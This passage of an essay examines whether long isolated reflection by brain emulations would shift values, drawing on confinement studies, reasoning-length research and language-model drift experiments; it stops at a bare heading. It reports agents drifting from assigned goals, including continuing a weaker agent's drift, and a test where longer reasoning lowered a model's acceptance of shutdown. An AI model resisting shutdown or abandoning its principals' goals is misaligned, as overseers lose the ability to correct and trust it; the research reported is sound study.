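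The accounts may each be partly right. *When do we experience effort?* rejects cost-based accounts but says that a signal of cost could reflect metabolic resources or damage to the body as well as missed opportunities. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy, opportunity costs, limited processing capacity and the gradual weakening of the processing units that sustain effort. Designers could presumably restore weakened units to their morning state, but expanding her processing capacity would give her greater ability as well as sparing her fatigue.

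One experiment suggests that even a physical intervention could have side effects. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the lateral prefrontal cortex before people repeatedly chose whether to do demanding memory work. According to the researchers' model, the disruption reduced fatigue after accumulated effort, but it also made people discount rewards more heavily when they had to work for them. A thinker treated this way might tire less and still avoid the hard questions. Disrupting a patch of brain is much cruder than resetting one chemical, so the experiment is a reason for caution about the chemical approach but doesn't refute it.

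Even if the designers could remove fatigue cleanly, the other half of the dilemma would remain. Suppose the emulation has not been tired for a thousand years, and someone asks her whether a twelve-hour working day is unjust. She can look up how exhausted people feel by the evening, but she may give that exhaustion less weight than she would have after her own last shift. The designers could let her get tired occasionally, perhaps for a week before she considers such questions. They would then have to choose how often and how tired, and a week of exhaustion might also make her too impatient to think the question through.

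### Telling a signal from a limit

Researchers could test the accounts of fatigue on people now. After a day of demanding work, they could offer some participants a much larger reward for continuing. If fatigue is mostly a signal that something else is worth more, the reward should bring performance nearly back to its morning level. If a by-product is impairing the brain, the reward should help less, and a treatment that cleared the by-product should help even without a larger reward. If both helped, the researchers would learn roughly how much of an emulation's fatigue they could remove without changing what she finds worthwhile.

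As with extra empathy, operators could test the removal of boredom by comparing copies of one person, only some of which could get bored. Every year, they could ask all the copies whether it would be good for everyone to repeat the best possible day forever. If the copies that couldn't get bored gradually warmed to the idea, the designers would know that they had removed something the person valued.

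However, even if each copy that could get bored had only a 1% chance of quitting each year, very few would remain after a thousand years. Those few would be the ones whose circumstances or habits had made them least inclined to quit, so they would be a poor guide to what the others would have said. The operators would do better to ask each copy for its verdict on the day it quit, and compare that with what a copy that couldn't get bored said the same day.

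## What isolation does to confined people, emulations and language models

Even if designers kept an emulation rested and interested for 10,000 years, they would have to decide what company she has, because people outside would be too slow to provide much. If Yudkowsky is right that other people help make a person nicer, she might come to care less about others during long isolation without having corrected any mistake.

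Nobody has spent a century alone, but prisons, polar stations and simulated spaceflights have cut people off for months at a time. Researchers who study these people have mostly measured distress, sleep and concentration. Distress, poor sleep and poor concentration could impair someone's reflection, but a person can be miserable for a year and still care about the same things. Only a few researchers have asked confined people what they value.

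### Prisoners in solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, with almost no contact with staff or other prisoners. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. Every study compared prisoners who had been in solitary with prisoners in the general population, so being in prison would not by itself explain any difference between the two groups.

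Five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, used symptom scales that the reviewers could combine. The isolated prisoners' symptoms were worse by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61), so a random isolated prisoner would have worse symptoms than a random prisoner from the general prison population about 62% of the time. In two studies, isolated prisoners were 1.56 and 6.89 times as likely to harm themselves. In another, of 229,274 people, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release.

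Officials don't choose at random whom to isolate, so part of the difference may come from the kind of prisoner who ends up in solitary. Several of the studies adjusted for earlier mental illness and other differences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The few studies that followed prisoners over time disagree. A Canadian study found that isolated prisoners improved over two months, much as other prisoners did. A Danish study found that isolated prisoners stayed depressed and anxious over three months while other prisoners improved.

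None of these researchers measured values. The closest they came was measuring hostility. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, a later review, cites a difference of 0.38 standard deviations in aggressive symptoms from an analysis of several kinds of solitary confinement. But a man who shouts at the guards after a month alone would get the same hostility score whether he had stopped caring about other people or was just desperate to get out.

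This evidence supports the LessWrong commenter's worry about shutting someone in a box to answer a moral question. It is less relevant to Christiano's deliberator, who would have pleasant surroundings and company. Prisoners in solitary lose work, visits and recreation as well as company, usually as punishment, and nobody has proposed extrapolating human values under those conditions.

### Winter in Antarctica

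People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station have work to do and colleagues to talk to, but they can't leave. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) followed 27 people in two crews through about ten months at Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,000 km inland. The crews regularly filled in questionnaires about their mood, their sleep and how they coped with problems.

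Every kind of coping declined towards midwinter. People made less effort to solve their problems, as the researchers had expected, but they also did less to avoid them, which the researchers had expected to increase. They distracted themselves less and told themselves less often that things could be worse. They also had fewer positive feelings, though their negative feelings stayed at the same low level. Sandal and colleagues suggest that they went into a kind of psychological hibernation, perhaps becoming indifferent or emotionally flat, but add that people may have been reluctant to report distress.

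Emotional flatness would be a serious problem for someone reflecting on what matters, because she might conclude that nothing matters very much. But at Concordia, people's positive feelings tended to recover in the second half of the stay. Thinking may also hold up fairly well in isolation. In *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, a study of a year in Antarctica, the team's average scores on tests of abilities such as memory and attention were the same in summer and winter, although members with depression did worse in midwinter.

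*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* describes a winter crew at another station who wore sensors that recorded who was near whom for ten months. The crew split into subgroups and grew more suspicious, despite being physically close. The same could happen in a community of emulations. Someone who distrusts half of her companions will probably discount their arguments, so a quarrel in the first year could affect what she believes about ethics much later. One critic of indirect normativity has pointed out that including many different people, which should help to catch mistakes, also makes the scheme more likely to fail because of how the group behaves.

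These three studies measured coping, mood, mental performance and trust, and none reports a change in values. *Examining personal values in extreme environment contexts* did use a values questionnaire with 21 Antarctic winterers, but its purpose was to compare them with mountaineers, soldiers and people in Mars simulations.

### Six men on a simulated trip to Mars

The longest experiment of this kind is Mars-500. From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow for 520 days, as if flying to Mars and back. They had delayed communications, limited supplies and a simulated landing halfway through.

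In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tested six men's mood and alertness every week but did not measure their values. The average depression score was 2.2 out of 100, and it roughly doubled between the first and second halves of the mission. Most of the increase came from one man, who reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another slept badly and made most of the mistakes on the alertness test. Two men showed no disturbance. On average, lasting differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers, so an extrapolation based on one isolated person could depend heavily on which person the designers picked.

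The men may not all have been candid. Before the mission, they took a test of how much people exaggerate their good qualities. The man who reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81, so Basner and colleagues can't be sure he was the only one who felt depressed.

### What happened to their values

A second group of researchers gave the same crew a values questionnaire every month. The version that crews in this research completed has 21 short descriptions of people, and each man rates how much each person is like him, from 1 to 6. One describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The answers produce scores for ten values: benevolence (concern for the people someone sees often), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition.

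Sandal and Bye (2015), in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, found that the Mars-500 crew came to put less emphasis on tradition, benevolence and stimulation, and more on self-direction. Sandal's earlier report on the same six men, *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, gives declines in achievement and tradition. Only the decline in tradition appears in both. In the earlier report the men saw one another as increasingly similar, but Sandal and Bye concluded that the crew probably became less cohesive. With so few people, the choice of analysis can evidently change the results a lot.

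A pilot experiment in 2009 had kept another six men in the facility for 105 days. *Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) reports that the crew's average scores for achievement, benevolence and universalism fell over time. With six measurements, a correlation with time has to reach about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the correlation for benevolence was −0.81. If ten values were independent and none of them really changed, at least one would still pass this test by chance about 40% of the time. Three passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but any one of the three results could easily be due to chance.

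The interviews make the results more believable, because they link some of the changes to events. Two men disliked the food so much that they lost a lot of weight, and hedonism rose among those who had trouble with the diet. The others resented it when mission control gave the two men better meals.

*Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) reports the first results of this kind from real spaceflights. Sandal and Smith questioned twelve men, who each spent between 168 and 215 days in orbit, once before launch, about every 30 days in space, and once about a week after landing. Benevolence fell until around the middle of the mission and then rose again, while hedonism and power rose and then fell.

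The shift was moderate. The published model gives an astronaut's benevolence score at questionnaire *t* as a constant plus −0.21*t* + 0.02*t*². Between the first questionnaire and the fifth, the score changes by (−1.05 + 0.50) − (−0.21 + 0.02) = −0.36 points. Because the coefficients are rounded, the true drop could be from about a quarter to half a point on the six-point scale. Around the middle of each mission, three crew members left and three others arrived. Sandal and Smith think that fitting in new people may explain some of the change, and that part would have little to do with isolation.

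Two smaller studies found the opposite for benevolence. Ma, Sandal and colleagues (2019), in *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, followed four Chinese crew members through 180 days of confinement. Their benevolence scores were higher in the last phase than in the first, their universalism scores were lower, and their power scores declined steadily. Mustapic and Zeger (2021), in *Positive growth and change of personal values*, studied a 36-year-old Croatian man who spent 47 days travelling alone to the South Pole. His benevolence score increased, and he was the only participant in these values studies who was truly alone.

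| Study | People and time | Emphasis that fell | Emphasis that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandal and colleagues | 6 men, 105 days | Achievement, benevolence, universalism | None clearly |
| Sandal and Bye | 6 men, 520 days | Tradition, benevolence, stimulation | Self-direction |
| Ma and colleagues | 4 people, 180 days | Power, universalism | Benevolence |
| Sandal and Smith | 12 men, 168 to 215 days | Benevolence, until about halfway | Hedonism and power, before declining |
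| Mustapic and Zeger | 1 man alone, 47 days | None reported | Benevolence |

The table covers only 29 people, which is very little evidence, but it suggests that confinement can shift people's priorities within a few months. The direction of the shift varies. In the groups where benevolence fell, it may have fallen because members spent too much time with the same people, whereas the man walking to the South Pole had no crewmates.

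The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from his score for each value, because some people give high ratings to everything. The adjusted scores show how much he cares about each value relative to the others. Suppose a man's average rating is 4, and he rates benevolence at 5 and hedonism at 3. His adjusted scores are +1 and −1. After a month of bad food, he raises hedonism to 5 and changes nothing else. If the ten values count equally, his average is now 4.2, so his benevolence score drops to +0.8 although he cares about his crewmates as much as before. If he instead came to care less about everything, as people may in a polar winter, his adjusted scores might not change.

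Universalism would probably matter more than kindness to crewmates for an AI deciding what to do with the universe. It fell in the 105-day crew and the Chinese crew, but it didn't change significantly in the astronauts during their flights, and they ranked it highest both before and after.

### Whether the changes were value drift

Sandal and Smith describe two ways surroundings can change a person's values. They can draw attention to a need, as bad food draws attention to the pleasure of eating. They can also make a value hard to pursue, and people often respond by caring less about it. This response is sensible in orbit, since it spares an astronaut months of frustration, but it would be a bad way to find out what someone wants. An emulation who can't walk in a forest might gradually stop minding, and then report that forests are not very important.

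Neither response corrects a mistake, so both might be value drift. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they endorse the change, and the questionnaire doesn't include that question. A man who values independence more after 17 months of following instructions might endorse the change because he thinks he learned something about himself.

The astronauts' priorities looked much the same after landing as before launch, which is the best evidence against lasting drift. The main exception was power, which they ranked higher afterwards. Earlier research based on astronauts' memoirs and interviews found larger changes, but many of those accounts date from long after the flights and were meant for the public. If the questionnaire results are right, designers should let the emulation return to ordinary life for a while before asking for her conclusions.

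In the earlier model of drift, a regular pull towards the starting point kept a person's values close to it indefinitely. For astronauts, this pull seems to come from going home, or from knowing that they soon will. An emulation secluded for a century would be far from any return for most of that time. A century is also about 70 times as long as Mars-500, and that 520-day experiment does not show whether the changes would level off or continue.

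### Emulations that grow old

Nobody has built an emulation of a human being. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a working copy would require much more than a map. Arguments about isolated emulations therefore cannot yet be checked by experiment.

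In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book that imagines an economy of emulations, Hanson argues that their minds would become less flexible with subjective age, even if their simulated brains never decayed. One of his reasons is that people, as they get older, keep much of what they know but get slower at learning unfamiliar things. The other is that when programmers keep adapting a large program to new tasks, its parts come to depend on one another in so many ways that every change risks breaking something, and eventually starting again takes less work. Hanson expects minds to have the same problem, so old emulations would retire and copies of younger ones would take over their work.

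The human evidence is ambiguous, because some of the decline comes from ageing brain tissue, which an emulation could avoid. But a mind might also become harder to change for the same reason old software does, because later parts depend on earlier ones. A woman who has spent 300 years building her views about justice on one early conclusion would have to rethink many of those views to give it up. Still, programmers can sometimes reorganize an old program, and people occasionally abandon a religion or an ideology late in life.

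Suppose Hanson is right. Take the woman who began by giving strangers' interests a weight of 50 and moved halfway to 90 each time she heard the same argument, until she was practically there. Now suppose she loses half of her flexibility each time, so that she moves half of the remaining distance, then a quarter, then an eighth. She goes to 70, 75 and about 77, and the distance that remains in the end is

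40 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 11.6.

She never gets past about 78, even if she hears the argument for a thousand years. Her rigidity keeps her from reaching 90 if that is what she would think after correcting all her mistakes, but it limits the damage if the argument is a clever trick. Losing flexibility would thus make her values more stable in old age, but only by making her errors harder to correct. It would also give the first arguments she hears more influence than later ones.

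### Pausing, resetting and copying her

Operators could do several things for an isolated emulation that nobody can do for a prisoner. The simplest is to pause her whenever she is waiting for a reply from someone outside. She experiences no time during a pause, so the reply seems to her to come at once.

Even with these pauses, the process could finish within a year. At a thousand times normal speed, a century of thought takes 36.5 days. Suppose that on each subjective day she asks people outside for replies that take them ten minutes in all, and the operators pause her until the replies arrive. Over the century, the pauses add up to about 254 days, so the whole process takes about 290 days. She would have outside company every day, and pausing would prevent loneliness while she waits. But her friends would live through less than ten months while she lived through a hundred years, so they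 wouldn't grow old with her, and she might soon have little in common with them.

Resetting an emulated person to an earlier saved state would remove any resentment or suspicion she had developed since then, along with everything she had learned in that time. Copies of her would share her blind spots, so they would be more useful for testing the effects of isolation than for keeping her company. Operators could keep one copy alone, put another among very different people, and see whether the two came to care about different things.

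A designer might hope to avoid all this by letting her learn while holding her values still. The difficulty is how brains learn. Neurons influence one another through connections of different strengths, and neuroscientists think that people form lasting memories largely by changing these strengths. Let *w* stand for all the connection strengths in the emulation and *a* for the activity passing through them at a given moment. In simplified form, each step changes the connections by

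wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + ηG(wₙ, aₙ),

where G is the brain's rule for changing them and η sets how fast it does so.

If the operators set η to zero, *w* never changes. She could still follow a conversation, because activity can hold a thought briefly, but she would forget it by the next day. After a century of reflection, she would have nothing except what she had written down. If η is above zero, she can learn, but the same process that stores an argument about justice also stores habits, grudges and new tastes. Reducing η slows all of these.

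The operators could try to freeze only the connections that hold her values, but they would have to know which ones those were, and human values don't seem to be stored separately from everything else. Freezing the wrong connections might stop her from learning that a friend had been lying to her, because learning this would change how she feels about the friend.

### Drift in language models

Even if nothing in her connections could change, her behaviour might still drift during a long conversation. Language models are a real example. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Its developers set its connection strengths, called weights, during training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so η is effectively zero, but the context, meaning the text the model has to go on, changes.

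Anthropic had two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, with little instruction beyond telling them to do as they liked. It reported the results in the model's system card, a safety report published in May 2025. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and they often included spiritual exchanges, strings of emoji or empty messages. In other tests, where testers gave the model a particular task or role, about 13% of the conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

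One possible explanation is that each copy amplified the other's tendencies. If each reply were 10% more spiritual than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after thirty increases. A human partner would probably have changed the subject. This is a reason to be wary of any plan to give an emulation copies of herself for company, since they would share her enthusiasms and might have nobody to interrupt them. However, Anthropic observed a change in what the copies talked about and how they talked, which doesn't show a change in what they would try to bring about.

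Tests of goal drift come closer to that question. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal in their instructions and had them act as agents, making a long series of decisions by themselves. The agents met competing goals, and in some tests they had to pursue a different goal first as a means to the main one. A person can drift in a similar way if she takes a demanding job to support her family and then neglects the family for the job.

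Some of the tests ran to more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), roughly the length of a novel. All the agents drifted somewhat, and more so when the task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure. The best of them, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. There was also evidence that agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern was already in their context as the context got longer.

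Newer models resist this pressure better, but they can pick up drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal even when the researchers pressed them to abandon it. But when the researchers started the same models off with a record of decisions by a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

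This result matters for plans that reset an emulation every morning and have her read the previous copy's notes. Resetting protects her from the effects of earlier days only to the extent that the notes don't bring those effects back. If Tuesday's copy had gone wrong, Wednesday's copy might read Tuesday's notes as a record of what they had both decided.

Researchers have also looked for drift inside models. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three models while they played 275 different characters. The characters differed mainly along a line with the usual helpful assistant near one end and stranger figures near the other. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on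 their own nature. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, harmful responses fell by roughly half, with little loss of ability.

The topic of conversation therefore made a large difference, even though the model was in conversation throughout. There is little reason to assume that the same is true of people, and that an emulation who spent a century examining her own mind would therefore change more than one who spent it on practical questions about hospitals or prisons. A model in these tests follows a goal typed into its instructions, or plays a character that its developers trained it to play. A woman's love for her children does not depend on her keeping track of an instruction she read 100,000 words earlier.

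The causes of drift are probably different too. A model learns to continue text, so it is unsurprising that it sometimes continues a bad pattern, whereas a confined astronaut may care less about his crewmates because he is tired of them. As far as anyone knows, models also don't become lonely when a user leaves, so leaving two copies to talk is a poor imitation of isolating a person. Recent models keep to their goals better than older ones under the same kind of pressure, so the tests may show more about how developers train models than about how minds behave over time.

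A user can also undo all of a model's drift by opening a new conversation, because the model's weights never changed. If a woman had reflected alone for forty years, her neural connections would have changed throughout those years. Sending her home might restore some of her old priorities, as it seems to have done for the astronauts. Only resetting her to her earlier state would certainly restore them all, and she would then forget the forty years of thought.

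## Whether more time on a question improves moral judgement

Suppose the woman who reflected alone for forty years comes home with the same priorities. Her reflection was useful only if it improved her judgments about particular moral questions.

If the neutrality claim is true and more thinking removes only error, researchers should be able to measure the improvement. A person who thinks longer should give answers that depend less on the order of the arguments and the wording of the question, since neither affects what she values. She should also contradict herself less. People who disagree because one of them has made a mistake should disagree less, although people with different values could reason perfectly and still disagree.

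Psychologists have looked for these effects in people, mostly over seconds or minutes. More recently, other researchers have looked for them in language models.

### Two minutes with an argument

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, reported two experiments in which reflection seemed to help. In the first, some people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, before they judged moral dilemmas. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think of 10. Solving the puzzles first made their judgements of the dilemmas more utilitarian, meaning they were readier to harm one person to save several.

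In the second experiment, people read about an adult brother and sister who choose to sleep together. They read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable, then answered either at once or after two minutes to think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had the two minutes. A defender of neutrality would hope for this result, because the extra time seemed to help people tell a good argument from a bad one.

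Neither result has held up well. A later paper with the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), repeated the second experiment twice with Czech students. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument did very slightly better than the weak one, but more time to think didn't increase its advantage. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two more failed replications, from 2018 and 2023. In the 2023 attempt, solving the puzzles first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

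Other research suggests that reflection can have nearly the opposite effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

Even if the original results had replicated, they wouldn't have shown that the more utilitarian answers were corrections rather than different answers. The researchers didn't ask what each person's own standards implied, so they couldn't tell whether the new answers fit those standards better.

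### Ten seconds to decide

Another well-known experiment suggested that thinking makes people more selfish. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak put people in groups of four and gave each some money. Each decided how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Every dollar paid in therefore earned the group two dollars but returned only 50 cents to the giver. Some people had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. In the version that other laboratories later repeated, the hurried people gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

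It is doubtful that hurrying makes people more generous. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017, the hurried people gave 0.4 percentage points less than the others. If the effect were real, extrapolation might make people less generous. A defender of neutrality could answer that hurried people misunderstand the game, and that those who wait work out that keeping the money pays better.

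The original analysis left out everyone who broke the time limit. In the replication, about 66% of the hurried group took too long, and leaving out the people who broke the rules made the hurried group appear about 10 points more generous. Such a gap can appear even if hurry has no effect. Suppose a third of people naturally decide fast and give 70% of their money, while everyone else decides slowly and gives 50%. Both groups give about 57% on average. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group only, its average rises to 70%, and hurry appears to make people 13 points more generous.

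The replication is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because most people in the hurried group missed the time limit. About 34% of them decided within it, compared with 7.5% of the group that was supposed to wait. If deciding quickly raised giving by 10 points, but the time limit had no effect on people who missed it, the two groups would have differed by less than 3 points.

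### Philosophers who pause to reflect

Professional philosophers have often thought about moral dilemmas for years, so if practice removes error, the order of the questions should hardly affect their judgements. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented similar scenarios in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. In one scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. People who have just considered the push tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly.

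The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, which makes Marcello's objection about the order of arguments more plausible. A philosopher who has condemned the push may condemn the turn as well to be consistent, and then adopt a principle that fits both answers. Her wish to be consistent would then make the effect of the order harder to undo.

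In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some philosophers wait before answering, and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. Order and wording affected these philosophers' answers no less than the others'. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these questions or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Markus Kneer and colleagues have since found that encouraging people to think harder about philosophical cases often leaves their answers unchanged.

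These are the best human experiments on the neutrality claim's prediction about order, and they count against it for short periods of reflection. The philosophers' training is weaker evidence than it seems, because few had spent it checking whether the order of two examples affected their judgements.

Philosophers also haven't converged on a moral theory over whole careers. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of theory, which focus on consequences, duties and virtues. This disagreement doesn't refute the neutrality claim, because philosophers' values may have differed from the start and universities reward people for defending a distinctive position. But it counts against the expectation that long reflection will lead people to agree.

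### Thinking that makes attitudes more extreme

Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found in the 1970s that merely thinking about something can make people's attitudes towards it more extreme. In a 1973 experiment by Sadler and Tesser, people heard a recording of a likeable or an unlikeable partner. Some then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the likeable partner liked him more than the distracted group did, and those who thought about the unlikeable one liked him less, although nobody had learned anything new.

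Tesser's explanation is that people have a rough picture of a subject, and as they think about it they come up with thoughts that fit the picture and reinterpret whatever doesn't. He and Christopher Leone found that the effect was stronger on subjects people knew well. For instance, men became more extreme about football tackles and women about fashions.

Careful thought should sometimes make people more certain, as a defender of neutrality could argue, but the direction in which their opinions move should not be so predictable. If a woman knows that an hour's thought will raise her opinion of a policy from 60 to 70 without her learning anything new, then either she already has a reason to hold the higher opinion or she has a reason to distrust what that hour of thinking does to her opinion.

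Suppose two people start at 60 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each period of thought moves them 10% further from the midpoint. After 17 periods they would be at opposite ends of the scale. If the effect kept growing like this, more thinking would move people's views further apart, but the experiments measured only short periods of thought, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Longer reasoning in language models

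Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can switch this reasoning off or lengthen it without changing the model's weights, so they can compare the same model's answers at different lengths of reasoning. This comparison is hard to make with people, because they remember their first answers.

Longer reasoning generally helps with mathematics and programming, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which it makes models less accurate. In one, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers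 and 30% of its longest.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this. The same problem would be harder to fix in moral reasoning, because nobody can supply moral questions with undisputed answers, except perhaps very easy ones.

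Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. It was the only model with a consistent decline. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and barely changed for DeepSeek R1.

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to write that it had no wish to continue existing. With long reasoning, it often described some reluctance to stop existing and then questioned whether the reluctance was real. The longer reasoning may have revealed a preference that the short answers omitted, or it may have produced more emotional text about a preference that never existed. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities, and its multiple-choice questions don't show what the model would do to avoid being switched off.

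Whether longer reasoning does harm may also depend on how developers train a model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes rewarding models that process sound for the quality of their reasoning. Longer reasoning hurt accuracy before this training but improved it afterwards, up to a peak at only 35 to 40 tokens. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computing works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to choose among them, and that length itself doesn't improve answers. Moral reflection can easily produce varied attempts, but people disagree about how to choose among them.

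### Moral answers with and without reasoning

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with light reasoning. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it.

| Model | Average reasoning per answer (tokens) | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed |
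|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed the models' justifications more often than their verdicts. Overall agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This rise is weak evidence of convergence because Madur picked those scenarios for the models' disagreement, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat if he had simply asked again. The rise is also not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests he ran.

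The evidence on consistency is similarly weak. With reasoning, three of the five models gave fewer conflicting verdicts when only a detail such as a person's nationality or age changed, and none gave more. But when Madur reworded ten scenarios without changing their meaning, Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts on all ten without reasoning and on nine with it. A 33-token chain of reasoning is also only a sentence or two, so it barely tests extended thought.

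*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared seven models with and without reasoning on a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. With reasoning, five of the seven models held that patient more responsible, which brought them closer to human participants. But when deciding who should get the kidney, the models mostly chose at random with or without reasoning, while 68% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. If reasoning had any effect on this decision, it moved the models further towards random choice.

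Models that chose at random usually wrote in their reasoning that the patient was responsible but that it would be unfair to act on this. A defender of neutrality could say that the models were applying their existing idea of fairness more thoroughly. That may be right, but the experiment also gives a reason not to treat agreement with people as a measure of improvement, because reasoning brought the models closer to people on one question and no closer on another.

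The effects of reasoning are also easy to confuse with those of wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that o1-mini, a reasoning model, gives far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. When the researcher reworded the question about turning the trolley, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, just as the reasoning models did. On the question about pushing the man, the reasoning models often gave the utilitarian answer with some wordings but mostly refused or rejected it with others. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, gave the most utilitarian answers.

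### Acting on stated values

More thinking might also help by bringing actions into line with values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten values they would encourage in various situations, then had them advise a user in the same situations. They scored how well the advice matched the stated values. On 500 situations, reasoning through four steps before giving advice lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.42 and the Llama and Qwen models' scores by similar amounts, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.50. Random answers would have scored about 0.30, so even the best match was poor.

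*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes the opposite effect in two other models. Asking them to think about what was at stake before they acted moved their choices towards their own moral judgments more than a non-moral task of the same length did. This comparison separates the effect of thinking about ethics from the effect of writing more text. The researchers also let one of the models reason about four times as long on 16 scenarios. Its decision stayed the same on 12, and the four changes went in both directions.

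The content of reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied situations such as a dog standing safely in five centimetres of water beside an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Four human raters always chose to rescue the object first, but models often moved the person or animal first, some even after correctly judging the object to be in more danger. When the researchers inserted into the models' reasoning the general rule that people and animals come before property, the models chose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often. Factual reminders reduced those choices by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. Someone who reflects for a long time might similarly adopt a good general rule early and apply it where the facts give no reason to.

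### Consistency without better judgment

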